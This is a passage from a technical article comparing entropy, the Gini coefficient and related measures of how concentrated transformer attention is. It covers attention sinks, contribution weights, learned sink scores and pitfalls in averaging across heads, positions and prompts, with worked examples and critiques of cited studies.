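| Effective number ÷ visible tokens | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.037 |

Splitting adds $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats to the entropy of any row, because each weight $a$ becomes two weights of $a/2$, and $-\ln(a/2)$ exceeds $-\ln a$ by $\ln 2$. The Lorenz curve doesn't change, so neither does the Gini coefficient. The unattended tokens add nothing to the entropy, but they compress the old Lorenz curve into the right-hand half of the plot. This halves the area under the curve and raises the Gini coefficient from 0.69 to $1 - \frac{1}{2}(1 - 0.69) = 0.845$.

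Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that passes Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning must also pass Babies. This rules out a measure that neither change affects, because one that passes Robin Hood and Scaling and is unaffected by splitting must respond to unattended tokens. The proof starts with $n+1$ copies of a row of $n$ tokens, which by Cloning are as concentrated as the original. It then empties one copy, giving each token's weight in equal parts to that token's counterparts in the other copies. These are Robin Hood transfers in reverse, so concentration rises. The result is $n$ scaled-up copies of the row plus $n$ empty tokens. By Scaling and Cloning, this is as concentrated as the original row plus one empty token, so adding the empty token raises concentration.

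If a head always attends equally to ten tokens, its entropy stays at 2.30 nats, but its Gini coefficient rises from 0.90 with 100 tokens visible to 0.99 with 1,000 and 0.999 with 10,000. If a head always spreads its attention evenly over the most recent tenth of the text, its Gini coefficient stays at 0.90, but its entropy rises by 2.30 nats with every tenfold increase in length. The choice of measure for comparing context lengths therefore depends on whether a researcher counts attending to a fixed number of tokens or to a fixed share of the text as the same behavior.

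Causal masks can inflate the Gini coefficient. Software usually stores attention as a square matrix, with zeros where the mask blocks later tokens. These zeros don't affect entropy, but they raise the Gini coefficient if the calculation treats them as visible tokens. Consider a head that spreads its weight evenly at every position of a 100-token text. Its Gini coefficient is 0 at every position when calculated over visible tokens only. When calculated over the full matrix rows, it is 0.90 at position 10 and 0.50 at position 50, and it averages about 0.50 over the text, which a reader would mistake for moderate concentration.

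Chalasani and colleagues dealt with a related problem in images. Most pixels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are black, so even an ordinary network can have a high Gini coefficient for the influence of its input pixels. They therefore reported how much the coefficient rose relative to an ordinarily trained network, rather than its absolute value. On MNIST, it rose by 0.06 for a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input.

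### Top-k weight, Hoyer sparsity and Rényi entropy

Researchers also use several other measures of concentration, and the two contested rows show how they relate to entropy and the Gini coefficient.

| Row | Weight on top 1 | Weight on top 10 | Hoyer sparsity | Effective number at order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 | 100 |
| Single-token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten-token | 0.10 | 1 | 0.76 | 10 |
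| Sink | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 2.0 |

The total weight on the top $k$ tokens is the easiest measure to understand. It is also the Lorenz curve read from the heavy end, so when the curves of two rows cross, which row ranks as more focused depends on $k$. For example, the sink row has more weight than the ten-token row on its top seven tokens, but less on its top eight.

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that squares the numbers before adding them. It applies this version to a language model's last hidden state, the vector from which the model predicts the next token, not to attention. Squaring gives large values more influence. In the sink row, the top ten tokens hold 73% of the weight but 99.8% of the squared weight, so a top-10 share is hard to interpret without knowing whether the weights were squared.

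Hoyer sparsity compares the sum of the weights with the square root of the sum of their squares. For an attention row, where the weights sum to one, it is

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{n} - 1/\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

and it runs from 0 for a uniform row to 1 for a single-token row. In Hurley and Rickard's comparison it comes second to the Gini coefficient and fails only Cloning, a criterion that they concede is open to argument in some applications. For lists of a fixed length, they note, both measures satisfy all the criteria. Even so, Hoyer sparsity rates the sink row as far more concentrated than the ten-token row, because squaring makes the 0.70 count for almost everything.

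Rényi entropy generalises Shannon entropy with an adjustable order $\alpha$:

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln \sum_{j} a_j^{\alpha}$$

The Rényi entropy $H_\alpha$ becomes Shannon entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Raising the order $\alpha$ gives tokens with large weights more influence relative to those with small weights. As with Shannon entropy, the exponential of $H_\alpha$ is an effective number of tokens. At order 2 it equals $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, and the Hoyer formula uses the square root of this quantity. Hoyer sparsity and order-2 entropy therefore rank rows of equal length the same way, from most to least focused.

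The ten-token row has an effective number of 10 at every order. The sink row's is 39.5 at order 0.5, 7.3 at order 1, 2.0 at order 2, and 1.4 as the order approaches infinity. The ranking of the two rows reverses at an order of about 0.9, just below Shannon entropy's order of 1. Below that point, Rényi entropy ranks them as the Gini coefficient does. A modest change in how much tokens with little attention count is therefore enough to reverse the ranking, so the reversal isn't peculiar to the Gini formula.

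The choice of measure can matter less on other data. In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of the next-token predictions that they decoded from each layer of several language models, and their results were equivalent across a range of entropy orders that included Shannon's. Jin and colleagues found that the last hidden state of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters became more concentrated as mathematics problems became harder, whether they measured it by top-10% energy (their name for the squared share), Hoyer sparsity or an entropy-based measure. Such agreement makes it less likely that a finding depends on the choice of formula. However, neither result concerns attention weights, where sinks produce the kind of row on which the measures disagree.

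### Choosing Gini for a vision transformer

In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) introduce GradSkip, a method that maps which parts of an image mattered for a classification. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat them as tokens. GradSkip weights each head by its importance, which combines the head's Gini coefficient with a gradient-based score that estimates its influence on the prediction. Buratti and colleagues chose Gini over Shannon entropy because it "inherently produces values normalized in the range [0, 1]", which makes it easy to combine with the gradient score.

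The Gini coefficient's range of 0 to 1 is a reason to prefer it to raw entropy, which can be as large as $\ln n$, but normalised entropy has the same range. Subtracting normalised entropy from 1 gives a score that is 0 for a uniform row and exactly 1 for a row with all its attention on one token, where the Gini coefficient only reaches $1 - 1/n$. The range matters even less in GradSkip because its next step divides each head's Gini coefficient by the sum over all heads in the layer, which would put raw scores from any positive scale on a common scale.

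The two measures also differ in how they combine rows, which the stated reason doesn't cover. GradSkip computes one Gini coefficient from all $n^2$ weights in a head's attention matrix, and this isn't the average of the coefficients of its rows. For 100 patches, a head with half its rows uniform and the other half each putting all their weight on one token has an average Gini coefficient of 0.50 but a pooled one of 0.74. If the whole matrix is rescaled to sum to one, its entropy is always the average entropy of the rows plus $\ln n$.

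The best argument for Buratti and colleagues' choice comes from their experiments. They ranked heads by each measure and built explanations from one quarter of the heads at a time. To score each explanation, they added or removed pixels in order of supposed relevance and tracked the model's output. Compared with using all heads, the quarter with the highest Gini coefficients improved the score by 0.264 (±0.210), and the quarter with the lowest entropy by 0.252 (±0.250). The correlation with the score was 0.387 for Gini and 0.368 for entropy. The least concentrated quarter lowered the score by 0.091 when ranked by Gini and by 0.038 when ranked by entropy.

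Gini therefore separated useful heads from less useful ones slightly better, but its advantage in the top quarter is small compared with the spread of the results. The comparison also applies to normalised entropy, because images of the same size have the same number of patches, so dividing by $\ln n$ doesn't change the order of the heads. On this evidence Gini is a reasonable choice, and normalised entropy would probably have done nearly as well.

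### A change in the third decimal place

Studies that report both measures for the same attention weights show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of measure. In *Can an Easy-to-Hard Curriculum Make Reasoning Emerge in Small Language Models?*, Fu (2025) trained GPT-2 small on reasoning questions in four stages of increasing difficulty and compared it with a baseline trained on all the questions together. The curriculum model had a lower average Gini coefficient (0.860 versus 0.863) and a higher average entropy (1.076 versus 1.054). Both differences point to slightly broader attention, which Fu interprets as the model searching more widely before it settles on a prediction.

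The Gini coefficient fell by 0.37% and entropy rose by 2.04%, but these percentages depend on where each scale has its zero. The Gini coefficient's distance from 1 grew by about 2%, from 0.137 to 0.140. The rise in entropy corresponds to an increase in the effective number of tokens from 2.87 to 2.93.

Fu reports that more than 95% of heads moved in the same direction as the average, with $p < 10^{-4}$ in a test across 288 heads, so random variation between heads is an unlikely explanation. But heads within one model train together and are not independent trials, so the result doesn't show that the curriculum was responsible. The relevant test would compare the change with the differences between several baseline models trained from different random starting points.

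Training length is another possible cause. Fu describes the two runs as having equal numbers of training steps, but the accuracy plots end at about 10,000 steps for the curriculum and 60,000 for the baseline. Zhai and colleagues saw entropy fall steadily during stable training of image models, so the longer run might have ended with lower entropy regardless of question order.

The averages are also uncertain by more than the reported effect. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, but Fu gives results for 24, in blocks of 4, 8 and 12. The overall figures match a plain average of the three blocks, which gives each layer in the smallest block three times the weight of a layer in the largest. Weighting all layers equally would lower the baseline entropy from 1.054 to 0.973, nearly four times the reported effect. According to the text, entropy increases most in the deepest layers, but in the table it increases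 most in the earliest (by 0.050 nats, against 0.007 in the deepest).

The Gini values may include masked positions too. The questions average 23 tokens, or 29 with their answers. Over visible tokens only, the average Gini for a 29-token text would reach its maximum of 0.863 if every row put all its weight on one token. The average entropy is above 1 nat, so not every row does this, and the average Gini must be below 0.863. Either the texts that Fu analysed were considerably longer, or the calculation counted the zeros at masked positions.

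Broader attention did not come with more correct answers. The curriculum model matched slightly more of the reference reasoning steps (0.90 against 0.88) but gave the right final answer less often (0.21 against 0.32). Because Gini and entropy agree, the average row probably differed slightly in spread between these two models, but the agreement can't show why, or whether the difference had anything to do with reasoning.

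## What uniform and concentrated attention signify

A head that gives every visible token the same weight outputs the average of their value vectors. This happens when the attention scores are all equal, because the keys are identical, the query is zero, or the keys differ only in directions perpendicular to the query.

Averaging removes much of what distinguishes one token from another. If 100 value vectors have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their average has a length of about 0.1. If every pair instead has a cosine similarity of 0.2 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), the average has a length of $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.2} \approx 0.46$, almost all of it along the direction that the vectors share. *Contribution Weights* reports similarities of about 0.2 between the value vectors of ordinary tokens in LLaMA-3.1-8B, so a head in that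 model that spreads its attention evenly would mostly pass on what the tokens have in common.

### Why a head may spread its attention

Some heads attend broadly because they have had little training. Before training, the query and key matrices typically hold small random numbers, so the scores are similar and the rows are nearly uniform. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, tracked attention entropy in each layer of a 10-billion-parameter language model. It fell steeply in the first few hundred training steps, then partly recovered and levelled off. In their design, a small auxiliary network chooses which blocks of text each position can attend to, and it is trained to match the model's own attention. Because that attention changed so fast at first, they let the model attend to the whole text during this phase, which improved later results on general tasks and on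 retrieval from long texts.

Trained heads can also have high entropy, as some do in BERT. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia segments, each made of two consecutive paragraphs and up to 128 tokens long, and averaged each head's entropy. Some heads, especially in the first layers, attended very broadly, typically putting at most 10% of their attention on any one word. If no weight exceeds 0.1, the entropy is at least $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats, and with 128 tokens it can reach $\ln 128 = 4.85$. Such a head outputs roughly a "bag of vectors", a blend of the sentence in which no word stands out.

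BERT adds a marker to the start of every input, and during its original training it had to predict from this marker's final vector whether the second paragraph really followed the first. Clark and colleagues found that attention from the marker had an average entropy of 3.89 nats in the last layer, equivalent to about 49 equally weighted tokens. In most other layers, the marker's attention was about as broad as that of the other tokens. Its attention is probably broad in the last layer because it collects information from the whole text just before the prediction that depends on it, though they inferred this from the training task and didn't test it by narrowing the marker's attention.

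A row may also be broad because many tokens matter. If the question is which word occurs most often in a text, every occurrence is evidence. A head that attended equally to 49 occurrences of one word would have the same entropy as BERT's start marker, although its attention would be selective and the marker's may not be. One way to separate the two cases is to keep the text and change the question. The weights should shift if the head gathers evidence for the question, but they needn't if it summarises the text.

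Lai and colleagues provide limited evidence that some tasks need broad attention. In their 109-billion-parameter model, each position attends to at most 2,048 tokens per group of heads, however long the text. On RULER with texts of 128,000 tokens, this model beat a full-attention version at finding planted facts (98.9 against 96.6) but did slightly worse at identifying the most common words (45.0 against 46.4). This fits the idea that counting words needs information from more places in the text, but the second gap is small and the comparison involves only one model of each kind.

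### Finding a word or keeping to a position

Low entropy is just as ambiguous. A concentrated row may pick out the one token that the model needs, or it may fall on the same relative position whatever the text contains. Results for four more relations in the grammar tests by Clark and colleagues show how hard the two can be to tell apart:

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
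| Determiner to its noun ("the" to "dog") | 94.3% | 51.7% (next word) |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb ("was" to "seen") | 82.5% | 40.5% (next word) |
| Particle to its verb ("up" to "gave") | 99.1% | 91.4% (previous word) |
| Noun modifier to its noun ("school" to "bus") | 70.4% | 70.2% (next word) |

The first two heads must respond to more than position. The particle head is the most accurate of the four, but always attending to the previous word would achieve most of that accuracy, and the best head for noun modifiers barely beats a positional rule. A head in layer 5 gives clearer evidence of retrieval. It links expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "she" and "the doctor", and chose a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for a rule that picks the nearest mention and 52% for one that looks for a matching main word.

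A head could score well on these tests even if it spread its attention fairly broadly. Clark and colleagues counted only which word had the largest weight, and the largest weight in a row can still be small.

Positional habits are easier to establish, because the weight stays at the same distance when the words change. Four BERT heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than half of their attention on the previous token on average, and five, in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6, put more than half on the next one. Such a habit can be useful. Varre and colleagues trained small models on sequences of random tokens followed by a cue that corresponded to one of them, and the models had to output the token that came after that one. First-layer heads typically attended to the previous token, which gave each position information about its predecessor. A second-layer head can use this information to find the token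 that followed the cued one. The first-layer row looks the same for every sequence, so its low entropy isn't a sign of selection, even though retrieval in the second layer may depend on it.

Low entropy can also accompany unstable training, as in the entropy collapse that Zhai and colleagues studied. In ordinary trained models, though, low entropy most often causes confusion when a head concentrates on a token that carries almost no useful information.

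### BERT's separators

BERT's input also contains a separator after each paragraph. In the 2019 study, this marker received over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. It occurs twice in a segment of about 128 tokens, so an equal share would be about 1/64. Heads in early layers favoured the start marker instead, and those in the deepest layers favoured full stops and commas. All of these tokens are always, or nearly always, available. Clark and colleagues noted that the two markers appear in every input and that BERT's training never hides them, and that full stops and commas are the most frequent tokens after "the".

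Clark and colleagues' findings suggest that attention to separators works as a "no-op", an instruction that does nothing, which a head would use when its usual function doesn't apply. For example, the direct-object head attends to a separator when the current word isn't a noun. They also tested whether a separator could collect a summary of its paragraph for other tokens to read. This would require it to attend broadly, but heads processing a separator put more than 90% of their attention on that separator and the other one.

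They then computed the gradient of the training loss with respect to each attention weight, to measure how quickly the loss changes as that weight changes. From layer 5 onwards, where BERT attends heavily to the separators, the gradients for attention to them were very small. They concluded that attending somewhat more or less to the separators makes little difference to BERT's output.

The test supports the slightly narrower conclusion that the separator itself contributes little. The gradient for a weight is the dot product of the token's value vector with the gradient at the head's output, so a short value vector is enough to make it small. But the weights in a row must sum to one, so any attention taken from a separator goes to other tokens, whose gradients may be large. Small gradients therefore don't show that the head could safely attend elsewhere. If the separator's function is to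 keep attention away from other tokens, we would expect moving that attention to do harm.

### Attention sinks

Researchers now treat BERT's separator tokens as an early case of the attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention but carries little information. A high share alone isn't enough, since an important word can also attract most of the attention. In left-to-right language models the sink is usually the first token, though full stops, line breaks and other tokens with weak meaning can also become sinks. In vision transformers it tends to be a patch of plain background.

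The most common explanation for attention sinks is that they let a head leave the vector at a position almost unchanged when nothing in the text is relevant to the query. Softmax makes the weights sum to one, so the head must attend to something even then. If it attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero, its output is also close to zero and barely changes the vector already at the position.

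Several experiments support this account. Su and colleagues report that sink tokens have unusually short value vectors across BERT, vision transformers and large language models. They also describe tests that relax the rule that attention weights must sum to one. Adding 1 to the softmax denominator cut the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3%, and sinks didn't form in models with sigmoid attention. Results from small models trained by Varre and colleagues hint at why sinks form. Almost no sinks appeared when training penalised only the final prediction, so that staying neutral on the random tokens before it didn't lower the loss.

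This account leaves open why the value vectors shrink and how the sink and the short vector develop together during training. It also has rivals, or at least companions:

- The sink's contribution to the output is nearly the same at every position and for every text, so the sink may serve as a constant that the head adds each time. When researchers gave a GPT-2 model explicit learned constants for this purpose, its sinks disappeared.
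- Attention to the first token may limit how much information positions exchange. Without it, their vectors could become too similar after many layers.
- Causal masking makes the first token visible from every later position, which favours it as a sink whatever purpose the sink serves.

These accounts mostly address different questions and could all be partly right, but they conflict on whether a head that attends to a sink is idle. On the no-op account, the head contributes almost nothing, while on the constant-bias account it contributes the same thing each time. On either account, the low entropy of such a row does not mean that the head is selecting information from the text.

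Papers use different rules to detect attention sinks. One rule in the survey counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives from all positions exceeds a threshold such as 1,000 times the average over tokens. Because each row of the attention matrix sums to 1, that average is always 1, and a token in a text of $L$ tokens can't receive more than $L$. So no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can pass that threshold, even if it receives all the attention. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each head by the average share of its attention that goes to the first token, and finds that switching off high-scoring heads has little effect. Varre and colleagues count a head as a sink head if its average share on the starting token exceeds 0.9 at positions where no informed prediction is possible.

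All of these except the first rule assume that the sink's position is known. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) therefore adds attention entropy, which is near zero when any single token takes nearly all the attention. However, entropy is also near zero for a head that always attends to the previous token or that retrieves the right word. A strong sink can also go undetected because the remaining tokens keep entropy well above zero. If one token of 10,000 takes 70% of the weight and the rest share 30% equally, the entropy is 3.37 nats, the same as for about 29 equally weighted tokens.

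### Separating the sink from the rest of the row

The split that gave the sink row's entropy earlier works for any row in which the sink's position is known. Let $s$ be the sink's share. The other tokens hold $1-s$ between them, so write their weights as $(1-s)p_j$, where the $p_j$ sum to one and describe how the remaining attention is divided. Then

$$H = -s\ln s - \sum_j (1-s)p_j \ln\bigl[(1-s)p_j\bigr]$$

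The logarithm of the product is $\ln(1-s) + \ln p_j$. Separating these two terms gives

$$H = \underbrace{-s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s)}_{h(s)} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $h(s)$ is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes, the sink and everything else. It can't exceed $\ln 2 = 0.69$. $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the row after we remove the sink and rescale the other weights.

The sink row looks concentrated, at 1.99 nats, because the perfectly even attention over its other 99 tokens ($H_{\text{rest}} = 4.60$) counts for only 30% of its value. The Gini coefficient behaves in a similar way. If the sink is the heaviest token and the row is long, the formula from the Lorenz curve gives approximately

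$$1 - G \approx (1-s)(1-G_{\text{rest}})$$

so a sink with 70% of the attention shrinks the row's distance from complete inequality to 30% of what it would otherwise be. For the sink row $G_{\text{rest}}$ is 0 and the approximation gives 0.70, close to the exact 0.69.

The next table shows how the total entropy changes with the sink's share of attention, for a head that spreads the rest evenly over 99 tokens and for one that spreads it over 10.

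| Sink's share | Rest even over 99 tokens (nats) | Rest even over ten tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.60 | 2.30 |
| 0.30 | 3.83 | 2.22 |
| 0.50 | 2.99 | 1.84 |
| 0.70 | 1.99 | 1.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

With no sink, the two heads differ by 2.30 nats. With 97% of the weight on the sink, they differ by 0.07, which would be easy to miss in an average over many heads. The sink can also reverse the comparison. A head that puts 90% of its weight on the sink and spreads the rest evenly over 99 tokens has lower entropy than one that puts 70% on the sink and spreads the rest evenly over ten. So when entropy falls, the head may have become more selective among ordinary tokens, or the sink may have grown. Reporting $s$ and $H_{\text{rest}}$ separately would distinguish these cases.

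### From attention to contribution

Removing the sink still leaves a row of weights, and what a weight does depends on the value vector it multiplies. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone combine the two. If a layer's output at some position is the vector $o$, and token $j$ adds $a_j v_j$ to it, the token's contribution is

$$c_j = \frac{o \cdot (a_j v_j)}{\lVert o \rVert^2} = a_j \times \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \times \cos(o, v_j)$$

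where $v_j$ is the value vector after the head has mapped it back into the space of the layer's output. A contribution is thus the attention weight, times the relative length of the value vector, times its alignment with the output. Contributions sum to one over all tokens and heads, but unlike attention weights they can be negative.

A token's share of the attention can differ from its share of the output. Suppose a single head has one-dimensional values, with a sink of weight 0.7 and value −0.1 and another token of weight 0.3 and value 1. The output is $-0.07 + 0.30 = 0.23$. The second token contributes $0.30/0.23$, or about 130% of the output, and the sink contributes about −30%, although it has most of the attention.

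Cunningham and Cirone measured the average entropy of the weights across the layers and heads of LLaMA-8B on educational web text. For contributions, they dropped the signs and rescaled each row to sum to one:

| What they measured | Entropy with the first token (nats) | Entropy without it (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 1.21 | 2.61 |
| Attention weight × length of value vector | 2.30 | 2.58 |
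| Contribution | 1.79 | 2.27 |

An entropy of 1.21 nats corresponds to 3.4 equally weighted tokens and 2.61 to 13.6, so leaving out the first token quadruples the effective number. Attention looks more concentrated than contribution when the first token is included, but less concentrated when it is excluded (13.6 effective tokens against 9.7). This happens because value vectors reduce the weight of the first token, the sink, which spreads the row out, and favour other tokens that align with the output, which narrows it. The length of the value vectors alone barely changes the entropy over the other tokens (2.58 against 2.61 nats), so most of the narrowing comes from alignment. LLaMA models with 1 and 3 billion parameters show the same pattern.

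The same study puts the first token's average share of attention in LLaMA-8B at 0.708 and its average contribution at 0.142. The 3-billion-parameter model has the same values to three decimals, which may be a copying error. These averages also can't be used directly in the decomposition, which holds for each row but not for averages over rows that differ in their sink share and in how they spread the remainder. An average entropy of 1.21 and an average sink share of 0.708 would give 2.08 nats for the rest, well below the measured 2.61.

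For tokens after the first, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in contributions, and the weight multiplied by alignment explained 83%. For the first token, the attention weight explained only 8%. Attention weight is therefore a rough guide to an ordinary token's contribution but hardly any guide to a sink's.

To check that contributions reflect what matters to a model, Cunningham and Cirone set the value vectors of selected tokens to zero in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the tokens with the largest contributions raised perplexity more than removing those with the largest attention weights, and removing the tokens with the smallest contributions did less damage. The main test protected sinks from removal, but when sinks could also be removed, removing the most-attended tokens made the models collapse immediately. This collapse shows that sinks are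 important to the models in some way, even if they carry no meaning, although Cunningham and Cirone interpret it as attention wrongly ranking sinks as the most important tokens.

### Does a sink do nothing?

That collapse fits the study's other main claim, that sinks actively suppress information. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector is short and points slightly away from those of the other tokens, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2. The other tokens' value vectors share a common direction, so many tiny attention weights can add up to an unwanted contribution along it. A vector pointing the other way would cancel part of that contribution.

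Cunningham and Cirone model the length of a head's output as

$$\lVert o \rVert \approx \sqrt{s^2\lVert v_1\rVert^2 + 2s(1-s)\gamma + (1-s)^2\kappa^2}$$

where $v_1$ is the sink's value vector, $\kappa$ is the typical length of what the other tokens contribute together, and $\gamma$ is the dot product of the two, which is negative when they point in opposing directions. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the output is shortest at

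$$s = \frac{\kappa^2 - \gamma}{\kappa^2 - 2\gamma + \lVert v_1 \rVert^2}$$

This is below 1 whenever $\gamma$ is negative, so the head's output is then shortest when some attention stays on other tokens. Their measurements of a sample head show such a minimum. The effect can be small. With $\kappa = 1$, a sink vector of length 0.2 and a cosine similarity of −0.2, the output is shortest when the sink receives 93% of the attention. Its length is then 0.185, compared with 0.2 when the sink receives all the attention.

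They also tested the claim by shrinking the sink's value vector step by step towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of LLaMA-8B, and perplexity rose steadily. If the sink only held spare attention, its value vector should hardly matter. Yet Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* that setting the first token's value vector to zero causes negligible loss of performance, which they take as support for the no-op account. Both findings can be true if the rise in perplexity is small. It seems safe to say that a strong sink greatly reduces a head's output, but whether the remaining output is useful is still disputed.

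### Models with an explicit sink

Some recent models no longer need a real token for this purpose. GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, gives each head an extra learned score, $b$, that competes with the tokens in the softmax but has no value vector. With $x_j$ for the score of token $j$, the weights become

$$a_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_l e^{x_l}}$$

The weights on real tokens now add up to $1-s$, where $s$ is the extra score's share. The experiment that cut the first token's share to 3.3% added 1 to the denominator, which is the special case $b = 0$.

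Unlike in ordinary softmax, the overall level of the scores affects the attention weights in this design. With token scores of 2, 1 and 0 and $b = 0$, the sink's share is 8%. Lowering all three token scores by 5 keeps the tokens' weights in the same proportions but raises the sink's share to 93%. The head can therefore give most of its attention to the sink when nothing in the text is relevant, instead of having to pick a token.

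Fu and colleagues show that the output of such a head equals $1-s$ times the average of the value vectors, weighted by the rescaled $p_j$ from the decomposition. The same is nearly true of an ordinary head whose sink has a value vector close to zero. Fu and colleagues compare $1-s$ to a gate that turns each head up or down. Models such as Qwen3-Next make the gate explicit by computing a number between 0 and 1 from the current token's vector and multiplying the head's output by it.

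All three designs can produce the same output and still give different entropies. Take a head that outputs 30% of the plain average of 99 value vectors:

| Design | How the head reduces its output | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 70% of the weight on a first token with a zero value vector | 1.99 with the first token, 4.60 without it |
| Learned sink score | 70% of the weight on the extra score | 1.99 with the extra score, 4.60 without it |
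| Explicit gate | A gate of 0.30 | 4.60 |

A researcher who measures entropy over real tokens would report 1.99 for the first model and 4.60 for the other two, and might conclude that newer models attend far more broadly. In a gated model, entropy can't show whether a head is on or off, because the gate isn't part of the attention row.

A learned sink score can also cause calculation errors. Software may return only the weights on real tokens, which sum to 0.30 in this example. Without rescaling, the entropy formula gives 1.74 nats, which is neither the entropy of the whole row nor that of the real tokens alone. The two versions of the Gini formula given earlier agree only because the weights sum to one. With these 99 equal weights, one version gives 0.70 and the other 0. Rescaling the weights first gives the correct value of 0 in both.

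A learned score does not always replace the first token as the main sink. Lai and colleagues tried one in the style of GPT-OSS and found that it absorbed most of the spare attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. It did not consistently improve perplexity, so they left it out of their final model. (In models of up to 2 billion parameters, Fu and colleagues found slightly higher average benchmark scores with a learned score or a gate than with ordinary attention.) In DeepSeek-V4, which has a learned sink score, the first token can still attract substantial attention. For such models, $s$ has to include both the learned score and the first token, along with any other token that absorbs attention but contributes little. Fu and colleagues suggest identifying these tokens by their high attention weights and short value vectors, which requires data from outside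 the attention row.

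## From single rows to a value for each layer

A layer curve has one value per layer, but a layer produces a separate attention row for every head, query position and prompt. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads per layer, so 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens give 3.2 million rows in each layer. To reduce these to one number, researchers must choose which rows to use, which tokens to count in each row, and whether to average before or after computing the entropy. These choices can change a layer's value by several nats, and some can change which of two layers looks more focused.

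### Averaging heads before or after taking the entropy

Suppose a layer has two heads, and one puts all its weight on token 3 and the other on token 8. Both rows have an entropy of 0, so their mean entropy is 0. Averaging the rows first gives a single row with 0.5 on each of the two tokens, which has an entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats. With sixteen heads that each put all their weight on a different token, the mean entropy is still 0, but the averaged row has an entropy of $\ln 16 = 2.77$ nats.

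Averaging first can never give the lower value. If a layer has $M$ heads with rows $a^{(1)}, \dots, a^{(M)}$ and their average is $\bar{a}$, then

$$H(\bar{a}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\bigl(a^{(m)}\bigr) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_j a^{(m)}_j \ln \frac{a^{(m)}_j}{\bar{a}_j}$$

The right-hand side is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the rows differ. It is 0 when all heads have the same row and positive otherwise. Since $\bar{a}_j$ is at least $a^{(m)}_j/M$, the ratio inside the logarithm is at most $M$, so the gap is at most $\ln M$, or 3.47 nats for 32 heads.

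The entropy of an averaged row therefore depends both on how concentrated the heads are and on how much they differ from one another. Suppose one layer has sixteen heads that each put all their attention on a different token, and another has sixteen heads that all spread their attention evenly over the same ten tokens. The first layer is more focused by mean entropy (0 against 2.30) but less focused by the entropy of the averaged row (2.77 against 2.30). If heads specialise in different tokens as depth increases, the entropy of the averaged row can rise even though every head's attention becomes narrower.

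Researchers use both orders. Li and colleagues average the rows of all heads in a layer and then take the entropy. When they describe a token as having diffuse support, each head could therefore be attending sharply to a different position. The layer as a whole would still draw on many positions, and their interpretation mostly depends on that.

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) also averages the rows across heads before computing entropy. It builds on DoLa, a method that tries to make answers more factual by contrasting the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. One of the paper's strategies picks the earlier layer whose averaged row has the lowest entropy, on the hypothesis that such a layer may rely strongly on specific evidence tokens. This rule also favours layers whose heads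 focus on the same tokens, because averaging sharply focused heads with different targets would give a high entropy.

Other researchers compute an entropy for each head and then average over the heads. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Sparse Growing Transformer* to decide which layers of a language model should repeat part of their attention step during training. Santiago Toledo and Martínez keep a separate value for every head. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) also starts with separate values, but then averages them over the heads.

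Mean head entropy is better for describing how narrowly heads attend, while the averaged row is better for describing how many tokens a layer draws on altogether. No head uses the averaged row, though, because each head applies its own weights to its own value vectors.

A layer's mean entropy can also be far from the entropy of every head in it. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data and has three heads per layer. On a simple multiplication task, the normalised entropies in the first layer were 0.22, 0.61 and 0.22. Their mean of 0.35 would suggest moderately concentrated attention, but two heads are much narrower and the third is much broader. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in a language model, where the layer with the highest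 mean entropy also had heads that behaved very unevenly.

Plotting the individual heads easily solves this. *Opening the Black Box* (2023), a study of language models on tasks that don't involve language, shows every head's entropy in one colour and the layer average in another. Chen and colleagues plot the variance between heads, which distinguishes a layer of similar heads from a layer of very different ones with the same mean.

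### The same problem with positions and prompts

Averaging rows over query positions before measuring concentration has the same effect as averaging over heads, including on the Gini coefficient. *LoopVL* (2026), which describes an image and text model that passes its input through shared layers repeatedly, uses a different order for each measure. It computes entropy for each query token in the reference answer and then averages the results. For the Gini coefficient, it averages the attention from all query tokens in the instruction and the answer, then computes one coefficient per head.

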